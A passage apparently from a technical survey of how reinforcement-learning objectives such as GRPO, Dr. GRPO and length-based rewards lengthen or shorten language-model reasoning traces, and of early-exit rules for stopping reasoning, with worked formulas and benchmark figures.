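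Zhai and colleagues try to prove the point mathematically. In their model of reasoning, a problem requires K successful advances. At each step the reasoner can stop and answer, write something idle such as a repeated check, or attempt an advance, which succeeds with probability p. The reward is 1 if it has made at least K successful advances by the time it stops, and 0 otherwise. According to their theorem, no strategy with a finite expected number of steps is optimal under this reward.

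The proof takes any strategy with a finite expected length and builds a better one that keeps attempting advances where the first would have stopped too early. The new strategy is certain to succeed eventually, while the old one supposedly always has some chance of failing.

But the theorem as stated is false. A simple counterexample is a reasoner that attempts advances until it has K of them and then stops. It always earns the full reward and takes K/p steps on average, or six steps when K = 3 and p = 0.5. The proof goes wrong by treating the number of successes as if the reasoner had fixed the number of attempts in advance, but this reasoner decides when to stop based on its successes so far.

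A weaker version holds if the reasoner can't tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose a problem needs one advance and each attempt has a 50% chance of making it. After n attempts, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The sixth attempt adds 1.6 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.1. If the reward doesn't penalize tokens, even the tenth attempt raises the expected reward, and no finite number of attempts is best. If each attempt lowers the reward by one percentage point, the reasoner should stop after six. Real models can partly tell whether an answer is right, and how well they can tell depends partly on calibration.

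The reward also gives models no incentive to add or avoid idle steps, so something else must explain why they write so many. Zhai and colleagues point out that all four of their models wasted a large share of their steps, although their training recipes had nothing in common except ignoring length. But they had no model trained with a length penalty for comparison. The two models trained directly with outcome rewards also differed a lot, with 69% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on MATH-500 redundant, compared with 91% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

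Incidental training settings can reverse the trend. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a small Qwen3 base model with two batch configurations. When they updated the model many times on each large batch of its own answers, its responses became shorter and its scores fell. With one update per batch, its responses lengthened steadily and its scores held up.

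A length limit acts as a crude penalty on tokens, since a model that runs out of room cannot finish its answer. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that NVIDIA raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Within 500 training steps, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%, so the extra tokens were useful here. Length and accuracy then levelled off together, with the average response well below the new limit, so spare room alone did not keep responses growing.

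### Why easy questions get longer traces too

Answers growing longer on hard questions is easy to understand, since a longer attempt may find the solution. The growth on easy questions is harder to explain, because when every sampled answer to a question is right, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so that question doesn't push the model towards longer answers.

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a model already answered correctly every time at the start of training. Its responses to them still grew longer, on both training and test questions. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another round of reasoning, became more common on easy questions and increased even more on hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check on hard questions, where doing so helps, and then does the same on easy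 ones.

This explains how a reward that doesn't depend on length can still produce waste. The model uses the same parameters for all questions, and the reward doesn't train it to drop a habit on the questions where that habit doesn't help. However, the evidence is correlational, and the training used GRPO, whose own length bias may have added to the growth in length on hard questions before that growth spread to easy ones.

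As with RLHF, reinforcement learning can instead shorten the traces of a model that begins with very long ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15,498 tokens and got 30.0% right. DeepScaleR-Preview, which other researchers made by giving that model further reinforcement learning, used 9,430 tokens and got 40.3% right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies finding that outputs may first shrink and then lengthen even within a single run.

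Hu and colleagues also describe explanations based on what happens inside the model during a single trace. One is internal conflict, in which the model goes back and forth between a quick first answer and a different one that its written reasoning points to. Another is failed checking, in which the model's activations contain information about whether its answer is right, but the model doesn't reliably use that information to stop. Both explanations are compatible with the lack of a penalty on tokens, because training without one would leave these behaviours uncorrected.

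### The length bias in GRPO

Liu and colleagues found that part of the growth comes from GRPO's formula. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, and GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers in the group. Without the clipping that limits the size of each update, the quantity that training maximizes is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ Aᵢ ρᵢₜ

where G is the number of answers, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ρᵢₜ is the ratio of token t's new probability to its old one. Apart from the shared factor 1/G, each token therefore has a weight of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Rambling dilutes the penalty.

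The division raises the probability of each token more in a short right answer than in a long one, so training favours shorter answers among the right ones. Among wrong answers, it favours longer ones.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), replaces |oᵢ| with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which had given extra influence to questions with lopsided results. The table compares the weights in a group where half the answers are right, using a constant of 1,000:

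| Answer | GRPO weight per token | Dr. GRPO weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

The important change in the last column is that a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its answer. The numbers are also smaller, but a higher learning rate can compensate for that.

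The flaw predates GRPO. The formula for PPO, an earlier algorithm that many RLHF systems use, does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. RLHF with that code could therefore have a length bias even if its human judges had none.

The net effect on length depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. It describes the bias as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, and more serious in a variant called GSPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a supervised method with similar weighting. Training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on only right answers, as the derivation predicts.

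The length of R1-Zero's answers is harder to explain by this bias alone. The formula favours length only among wrong answers, but R1-Zero's right and wrong answers were both about eight times as long as the base model's. The comparison isn't decisive, because R1-Zero's right answers included solutions to harder problems, and a model that learns to ramble through training on its wrong answers may also ramble in its right ones.

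### What the correction changes

Liu and colleagues trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using a correctness-only reward. Responses lengthened under both methods as the reward rose, but once the reward's rise slowed, only GRPO's responses kept growing. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as GRPO and its wrong answers were substantially shorter, so it saved tokens without a length penalty.

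Training with Dr. GRPO also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%. This shows the method works but doesn't measure the benefit of correcting GRPO, because the paper reports no copy of that model trained with GRPO.

The correction reduces bias but makes updates noisier, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, and *VL Norm* (2025) derives a similar result. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO's averaging with averaging over all the tokens in a group, which also gives every token in the group the same weight for a given advantage. Neither was consistently more accurate. For Qwen3-1.7B on one training set, average peak accuracy was 49.5% with GRPO's rule and 48.8% with token averaging. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another, it was 34.1% and 35.4%. Token averaging has its own bias, because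 it gives more influence to whichever answers in the group are longer, the right ones or the wrong ones.

The size of the problem also depends on the model. Nohara and colleagues found that GRPO's averaging left wrong answers much longer than right ones in a small Qwen3 base model, whose answers to the same question varied widely in length. Training was stable for a distilled DeepSeek model, whose answers varied much less. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses lengthen but accuracy doesn't improve.

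Correcting the averaging does not penalize extra tokens, and Nohara and colleagues' experiments show how much difference a penalty can make. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with token averaging and no length penalty. On AIME 2024, it used more than 12,000 tokens and got 19.5% right. The best version trained with a length penalty got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens. They chose that version from several penalty strengths by its results, which somewhat overstates its performance, but the gap in tokens is large. On the harder AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length throughout the range they tested, from 13.3% to 21.5%, so the longer traces were useful there.

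Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem to find out why extra length could lower accuracy. In the models with longer traces, the most common answer was right more often, even where average accuracy had stopped rising or had fallen, but individual answers also varied more. Longer traces could therefore still help someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one, but with a single sample they would use more tokens and might give a worse answer.

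## How length rewards and preference pairs make reasoning shorter

The same training methods that lengthen reasoning traces can also shorten them. A developer can mark the shorter answer in each pair as preferred, or use a reward that falls as the answer gets longer. In most work on this, researchers start with a model that already reasons at length and train it further.

### Preferring the short answer

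Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried both approaches in early 2025. To build its preference pairs, Moonshot sampled several answers to each question from the model and used the shortest correct one as the preferred answer. The rejected answers were longer, and were either wrong or correct but 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, according to the *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025). Moonshot then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

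Preference pairs in which both answers are correct mainly teach the model to be brief, while pairs that include a wrong answer also teach it to be correct. DPO's sum over tokens can favour long answers, but in these pairs the longer answer is the rejected one, so the sum favours the shorter answer.

Moonshot compared DPO with other ways to get a short-reasoning model, including averaging the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one, which needs no training. Reinforcement learning with a length reward used tokens most efficiently. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, well below the 77.5% scored by the full long-reasoning version of k1.5.

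### Rewards that depend on length

Moonshot's length reward compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question:

λᵢ = 0.5 − (lenᵢ − min_len) / (max_len − min_len)

A right answer receives a length reward, λᵢ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives λᵢ only if it is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. Moonshot multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. The length reward could slow learning early on, so Moonshot began training without it and added it later.

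The user can also set the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training question, with targets between 100 and 4,000. Their reward for hitting the target exactly is

r = c − 0.0003 × |target − length|

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

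r = c × clip( 0.0003 × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1 )

Clipping keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the target length, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer.

Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-Preview, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On mathematics, the average length came within about 3% of the target, although overruns and underruns cancel out in that average. On tasks unlike the training data, the length error was 20–40%. The exact version was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without length control, while L1-Max was as accurate as that model. When limited to short answers, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with 720 tokens, compared with 41.0% with 752 tokens for a non-reasoning Qwen model of the same size. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how NAVER,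 a South Korean company, later used both rewards on its own model with targets of up to 16,384 tokens.

A hard cap is simpler still. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, kept the correctness-only reward but discarded everything after a limit of L tokens before marking the answer:

r = 1 if the first L tokens contain a right final answer, and 0 otherwise

If every answer to a question exceeds the token limit, they all score zero and the question gives GRPO no training signal. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. At each stage they kept the version of the model that gave the shortest answers without its accuracy on older AIME problems falling by more than a tenth. The figures below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

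| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The cap that produced the 65% saving in the first row may also have reduced accuracy, with gains from ordinary training hiding the loss. The distilled model in that row had never had reinforcement learning, which would probably have raised its accuracy without any cap. DeepScaleR-Preview is the same model after such training, and it lost 2.5 points.

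Hou and colleagues also compared the two versions of the distilled model at close to matched accuracy by cutting both off at various budgets. On MATH-500, the pruned version reached similar accuracy with about half the thinking tokens, so at least on these easier problems the training did more than trade accuracy for brevity. In its traces, phrases that signal hesitation became much rarer and those that signal checking slightly rarer, while calculation took up a larger share of the text.

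### How the rewards change the advantages

Suppose a model gives three answers to one question: a right answer of 1,000 tokens, a right answer of 5,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens. If the reward depends only on correctness, the answers get 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so GRPO gives both right answers the same advantage, +0.71, and the wrong one −1.41.

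Moonshot's formula gives the three answers length rewards of +0.5, −0.5 and 0. With a weight of 1, the total rewards become 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is still 0.67, but the long correct answer now scores below it, so training makes that answer less likely. With a weight of 0.5, its reward stays just above the mean. The table shows the advantages under each reward.

| Reward | Right, 1,000 tokens | Right, 5,000 tokens | Wrong, 3,000 tokens |
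|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Moonshot's length reward, weight 0.5 | +1.14 | +0.16 | −1.30 |
| Moonshot's length reward, weight 1 | +1.34 | −0.27 | −1.07 |
| L1-Max, target of 4,000 | +1.39 | −0.46 | −0.93 |
| ThinkPrune, cap of 4,000 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

(Moonshot's own algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.)

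Under the hard cap, the long correct answer gets the same low reward as the wrong one. This does little harm if the model can usually solve the question in 1,000 tokens. But if the short answer was a lucky guess and the long one was a sound solution, training reinforces the guess.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, designed a reward to prevent this. It penalizes only right answers that exceed an estimated best length, and it recalculates the weight of the penalty for each group:

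weight = share of wrong answers / (mean length reward − lowest length reward)

This is the largest weight that leaves no right answer with a negative advantage. In the example, SmartThinker estimates the best length at 1,000 tokens. The long right answer is 4,000 tokens longer than that, and the weight is 0.000125, so the answer's reward is 1 − (4,000 × 0.000125) = 0.5. That equals the group's mean reward, and the three advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

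If every answer in a group is right, the weight is zero and the question doesn't train the model to be brief. Models often waste the most tokens on such questions. SmartThinker still halved the length of a small model's traces on the fairly easy MATH-500, presumably because what the model learned on harder questions carried over.

### Adapting to the question

A fixed penalty treats a long answer to a hard problem like a long answer to a simple sum. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use a bonus that shrinks with length. A right answer earns

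r = 1 + α / lengthᵞ

and a wrong one earns nothing. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, shortening a right answer from 600 tokens to 300 adds 0.068 to the reward, while shortening one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds only 0.008. Correctness therefore dominates on questions that need long answers.

This depends on the training algorithm. Ling and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so in a group where every answer was right, it would scale even reward differences of 0.008 up to full size. The reward also uses length as a stand-in for difficulty, so it does little to shorten the answer when a model writes 10,000 tokens about an easy question.

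Ling and colleagues trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems from GSM8K. Its answers to GSM8K test questions shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, its answers shrank from 12,816 tokens to 9,056, and accuracy rose from 54.7% to 55.7%, a negligible change on 30 problems.

SmartThinker estimates a best length for each question from the sampled answers. It assumes that the lengths of all the answers and of the right ones both follow normal distributions. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of all the lengths, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of the right answers. If the right answers vary less, the length with the highest chance of success is

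(σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

For example, if all answers average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the best length is about 3,700 tokens. SmartThinker makes this estimate from only eight answers, so it is rough. In three models, average length fell by 36–48% and accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.4 points. But Hu and colleagues don't report results for the same models trained with the 8,000-token limit and no length reward, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in length came from the reward.

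A comparison by He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, suggests that this missing control matters. Their method, CARE, samples 16 answers to a question and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

r = c + d × length / L_max

where L_max is the length limit in training. If the shorter half is more accurate, d is −1 and length lowers the reward. If the longer half is more accurate, d is +1, and if they tie, d is 0. He and colleagues also trained copies of each model with a correctness-only reward under the same limit of 6,144 tokens. The table gives average accuracy and tokens on four mathematics benchmarks.

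| Model | Before training | Correctness only | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

Correctness-only training cut length by 22–30%, which is about three-quarters or more of what CARE saved. The training limit probably acted as a hard cap on length. CARE saved another 8–11% and was more accurate. Part of the accuracy gain over the untrained models may come from the test limit of 16,384 tokens. On the hardest benchmark, those models averaged about 14,000 tokens, so many of their traces must have hit the limit before reaching an answer.

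Adapting answer length to difficulty doesn't always work. DAST, an earlier method that allots more tokens to harder questions, reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.7% to 44.1% in the same tests and slightly lengthened its answers. As an explanation, He et al. report that in the untrained models, length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solved. It mattered mainly on questions the model solved 25–75% of the time, where accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers.

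A reward that doesn't depend on length can also shorten traces. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (Bin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct answers in which the model was, on average, less uncertain about each next token. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Qwen3-4B's responses became 71% shorter on GSM8K and 39% shorter on MATH-500, with little change in accuracy.

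### Giving credit to parts of a trace

All these rewards score the whole answer. If a model finds the right answer, doubts it and ends with a wrong one, GRPO penalizes the tokens that found the answer as much as those that abandoned it. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, address this with a method called DASH. It searches the trace for places where the model commits to an answer, such as "the answer is 12", and divides the trace there. With A as the trace's ordinary GRPO advantage, each token after the first such answer gets

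+|A| × d, if its segment ends in a right answer
−|A| × w, if its segment ends in a wrong answer

The factor d shrinks each time the model reconfirms the same right answer, so each repeated check earns less. The factor w rises from 1 to 3 over a wrong segment, so the penalty grows as the model continues in the wrong direction. If the model finds the right answer and then loses it, the reasoning before its first answer gets a small positive advantage.

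Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. Adding DASH raised the average from 57.0% to 57.5% with GRPO, and from 58.1% to 59.5% with Dr. GRPO, the version without GRPO's length bias. These gains are modest, and on AIME 2025 DASH lowered Dr. GRPO's score from 50.3% to 47.5%.

DASH mainly improves accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting reasoning as longer but more productive, and say the model more often notices and resolves contradictions. They also tried a simple bonus for short correct answers. Average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on AIME 2024 was 58.5%, compared with 61.8% for plain GRPO and 60.5% before training. The bonus also made the model worse at recovering from wrong intermediate answers.

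### When length rewards backfire

A reward for short answers can eventually produce long ones. He and colleagues trained the three Qwen3 models with the simplest possible length penalty:

r = c − length / L_max

Qwen3-4B's answers at first became shorter without losing accuracy. Later in training, their average length rose again, even though correct answers kept getting shorter. Wrong answers remained much longer than correct ones, and a growing share of responses never reached a final answer. Accuracy among the responses that did reach one stayed stable, so the problem would not show up in that measure alone. Qwen3-8B's answer length rebounded less. Qwen3-1.7B's answers suddenly became much shorter after about 35 training steps, and its accuracy fell.

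The rebound is odd because the reward also penalizes long wrong answers. He et al. conjecture that continued pressure for brevity damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it wrote incoherent text on more and more questions. GRPO's length bias may also have contributed, since their training formula divides by answer length and they did not test it without that division.

Penalizing the length of wrong answers can also reward a model for giving up early. When every answer to a question is wrong, length alone determines the advantages, so the shortest answer gets the highest one. SmartThinker and the reward from Ling and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the length of wrong answers.

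Strong pressure to shorten traces can also remove useful reasoning. QwQ-32B kept most of its accuracy on AIME 2024 when Hou and colleagues cut its average trace from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000, but further cuts lowered accuracy sharply. The damage may show up only on hard or unfamiliar problems. Hou and colleagues' fully pruned version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored slightly higher on average than the original in their own tests. But when Hu and colleagues tested it on AIME 2025, it scored 16.7%, compared with 24.2% for the original. The size of that drop is uncertain because the test used only four attempts at each of 30 problems.

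A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that training made a model less efficient. ShorterBetter trains a model to bring its answers closer to the length of the shortest correct one in the group. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it cut the same small model's output from 9,980 tokens to 2,327 and lowered its accuracy from 60.7% to 52.3%. But the original model scored only 41.9% when its output was cut off at about 4,000 tokens, so ShorterBetter was more accurate than simple truncation and used fewer tokens.

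### What caused the savings

Whether training shortens or lengthens responses depends on what the developer rewards. He and colleagues also reversed the sign of their penalty, so that every extra token raised the reward. The same three models then wrote increasingly long responses, often by repeating themselves, until many reached the length limit. Only about 35% of the smallest model's responses still contained a final answer.

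None of these objectives rewards honesty or safety. Training for length can remove wasted tokens, sometimes with no loss of accuracy, but this doesn't show that an aligned model needs less compute, because a developer could use the same preference pairs to make a dishonest model more concise.

These results also make it harder to attribute shorter answers to alignment training. Even correctness-only training under a token limit shortened the Qwen3 models' answers, so leaving the length penalty out of an honesty reward doesn't isolate the effect of honesty. A fair test of honesty training needs a second copy of the model, trained on the same questions with the same limit but without the honesty reward.

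## Stopping a model's reasoning early

Early exit shortens a reasoning trace without retraining the model. The system monitors the trace as the model writes it and, when a stopping rule is met, inserts the marker that closes the thinking section. The model then answers from the reasoning it has done so far.

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes early exit as a repeated decision to stop or continue, based on the question and the trace so far. To build an early-exit rule, a developer chooses a signal, decides how often to read it, and sets the threshold that ends the trace.

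Reading the signal also uses compute. Suppose a trace would run to 8,000 tokens, but a rule that checks the signal every 100 tokens stops it at 6,000. If each of the 60 checks uses as much compute as generating one token, the net saving is 1,940 tokens. If each check requires a trial answer of 50 tokens, the checks use 3,000 tokens, which is more than the 2,000 saved by stopping early.

Tan and colleagues also used several early-exit signals to decide, before the model had written anything, whether it needed to reason at all. The signals were unreliable at this stage. On the science questions in GPQA, an entropy rule cut a 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by 21% without reducing accuracy, but it saved less than 2% with a 32-billion-parameter model. A rule based on stated confidence halved the smaller model's tokens but lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to 29.3%. Much of the information a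 stopping rule needs seems to come from the reasoning trace.

### Entropy after a trial end marker

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, use a very cheap signal. After each paragraph of the trace, their method temporarily adds the end-of-thinking marker and looks at the probabilities the model gives to the next token. It computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The entropy usually starts high, then falls and levels off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. The rule therefore ends the trace when the entropy stops changing:

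1. Set a running mean M and a running variance V to zero. Choose a weight α between 0 and 1, and a threshold δ.
2. Let the model write a paragraph, then measure the entropy E after a trial end marker.
3. Update M to (1 − α)M + αE, then update V to (1 − α)V + α(E − M)².
4. After n paragraphs, compute V′ = V / (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ), which corrects for V starting at zero.
5. If V′ is below δ, close the thinking section and let the model answer. Otherwise, remove the trial marker and return to step 2, unless the trace has reached its token limit.

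Here is the rule applied to an invented trace, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.02:

| Paragraph | Entropy E | Mean M | Variance V′ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.640 | Continue |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.240 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.154 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.120 | Continue |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.070 | Continue |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.037 | Continue |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.019 | Stop |

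The entropy levels off at the fourth paragraph, but the variance doesn't fall below the threshold until the seventh. If the model would have written 12 paragraphs of 200 tokens each, stopping there saves 1,000 of 2,400 tokens, minus about seven tokens for the checks. Wang and colleagues found that an α of about 0.2 works well for most problems. That value gives older readings more weight than in this example, so the rule reacts more slowly.

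EAT reduced token use by 12–22% on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared it with the simplest form of early exit, a fixed token limit for every question. Each of EAT's entropy checks took less than 0.1 seconds, even on an 8,000-token trace. The researchers also tried sampling several trial answers and stopping once these agreed, but that worked well only with at least 16 samples, and generating even one took more than 50 times as long as an entropy check.

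A different model can compute the entropy, which helps when a company hides its model's probabilities but shows its reasoning trace. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model running locally stopped Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet early on three AIME questions, saving at least a minute on each.

The rule tests whether the entropy is steady, not whether it is low. If the entropy in the example alternated between 1.0 and 0.4, the variance would settle near 0.04 and the rule would never end the trace. Something similar happened on GPQA, where the method often used its whole budget on questions the model could not solve. Wang and colleagues' main GPQA results leave those questions out, so they overstate what a user would save. The signal may also be weak for tasks with long answers, such as programming, because the first token gives little information about the rest.

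### Predicting whether the answer has appeared

A developer can instead train a small network to recognize when to stop. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) collected tens of thousands of finished traces and had another language model find where each trace first reached its final answer. They labelled every token before that point 0 and every later token 1. They then trained a predictor, made of one extra transformer layer and an output head, to infer each token's label from the reasoning model's internal activations.

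During use, the predictor guesses at every token, and the system closes the thinking section when most of the last ten guesses are 1. This shortened traces by 14–55% on average across tests in mathematics, science and programming. On a sample of MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-8B's average response time fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, although the predictor slowed token generation by 10.8%. It slowed the larger Qwen3-14B by 7.5%.

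Averaged over 3,200 traces, the model's confidence in its next token also changed sharply where the final answer first appeared. "Hmm" and "okay" were more common before that point, and "another" was more common after it. These patterns are too noisy to use on a single trace, so Nagle and colleagues trained a predictor. Predictors trained on one kind of task usually stopped the model later on other kinds and saved fewer tokens.

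The labels also limit what the method can fix. If a model finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one, the training data mark the point where the wrong answer appears as the time to stop. A perfect predictor would save the tokens generated after the mistake but would not prevent the mistake.

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a simpler predictor and choose its threshold statistically. They divide the trace into steps at blank lines near words such as "wait" and "but", and average the model's activations over each step. A linear probe, essentially a weighted sum of those activations, then estimates the chance that stopping now would give the same answer as using the full budget. The probe can be trained without knowing the right answers.

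In one example, a model had to find the remainder when the 1,994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. The probe's estimate was 0.34 before the model reached the right answer, 63, and 0.72 when it did. The model then had doubts, and the estimate fell to 0.65 and 0.48. When the model returned to 63, three steps after first finding it, the estimate rose to 0.99. A threshold of 0.7 would have ended the trace at the first appearance, and one of 0.9 at the second. (In use, the rule averages ten steps, so it would react later.)

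Wu and colleagues choose a threshold by starting with the most cautious one and relaxing it while the error rate on 450 calibration questions stays convincingly below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10%. A threshold that causes 30 errors passes, because a rule with a true error rate of 10% would make 30 or fewer errors only about 1% of the time. A threshold that causes 40 errors fails, even though 40 out of 450 is below 10%, because the same rule would make 40 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

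The guarantee covers only questions similar to those in the calibration set. On such questions, the method cut thinking tokens by up to 60% while preserving accuracy, but the test had only 50 questions. On other benchmarks it saved at most 20%, and on MATH-500 it was no more efficient than a fixed token limit. A second probe, which predicted whether the answer was correct, was overconfident because the model never solved some of the questions.

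### Letting the model judge its own reasoning

Another method has the model rate whether its reasoning is sufficient. DTSR, described in *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), detects words that often begin another round of verification, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". When one appears at least 64 tokens after the last check, DTSR sends the question and the trace so far to the same model in a separate prompt and requests a score from 0 to 100. The trace ends only if the score is 100. In one mathematics example, the model scored its reasoning 75 at the first check and 100 at the fourth.

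DTSR cut the output of three Qwen3 models by 29–35% on five benchmarks, while average accuracy changed by −0.9 to +0.4 points. Each check requires the model to read the whole trace in a new prompt, but the average time on MATH-500 still fell from 3.1 to 1.9 seconds. Checking more often made the method slower, and checking less often made it miss good places to stop.

Xiang and colleagues also asked for the score as part of the model's ongoing reasoning. With the same threshold, Qwen3-14B used 3,254 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 2,247 when it scored the trace as an outside judge. Accuracy was 94.2% instead of 95.0%, a difference of four problems. The model seems better at recognizing sufficient reasoning when it judges the trace from outside.

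DTSR was compared with DEER, an earlier method that has the model write a trial answer at words like "Wait" and stops the reasoning if the answer's tokens have high probability. Qwen3 models also give high probabilities to wrong answers, so DEER additionally required the model to produce the end-of-thinking marker itself after the trial answer. Accuracy fell without that requirement. Using the marker alone was more accurate than using high probability alone.

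### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

A model can be confident in an answer before it has finished exploring the problem. Min and colleagues therefore look for convergence, the point where new steps mostly repeat old ones. Their method, PUMA, uses a small model that converts each reasoning step into a list of numbers and compares it with the previous step. They trained this model to distinguish repetition from progress, because a step can be worded like the previous one and still advance the solution.

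PUMA prompts the model for a trial answer at two repetitive steps. It normally stops the trace only if the answers match, confidence in the first is above 98%, and confidence in the second is at most three points lower. After 50 steps, it can also stop the trace during a run of repetitive steps, even with less confidence in the answer. Most traces that it stopped this way would have reached a wrong answer anyway.

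Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA used 26% fewer tokens, even counting those spent on trial answers. Min and colleagues found that the models generated 41–52% of their tokens after reaching their final answers, so PUMA's savings were roughly half that share. Checking for repetition before requesting a trial answer also improved accuracy. Without this check, savings for one model rose from 36% to 46%, but accuracy fell by four points and the system requested 3.3 times as many trial answers.

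### Mistaking a provisional answer for a settled one

A model may repeat an early guess several times before it does the reasoning that would correct it. Min and colleagues tested two methods that rely on agreement between trial answers. Answer Convergence stops when consecutive trial answers match, while Dynasor prompts the model for one at fixed intervals and also checks for signs of uncertainty. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks and the change in tokens.

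| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-Nemotron-8B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1%, −82% | 21.9%, −84% | 23.2%, −91% |
| Dynasor | 45.9%, −37% | 58.3%, +5% | 79.7%, −3% |
| DEER | 57.9%, −22% | 61.2%, +31% | 81.3%, −22% |
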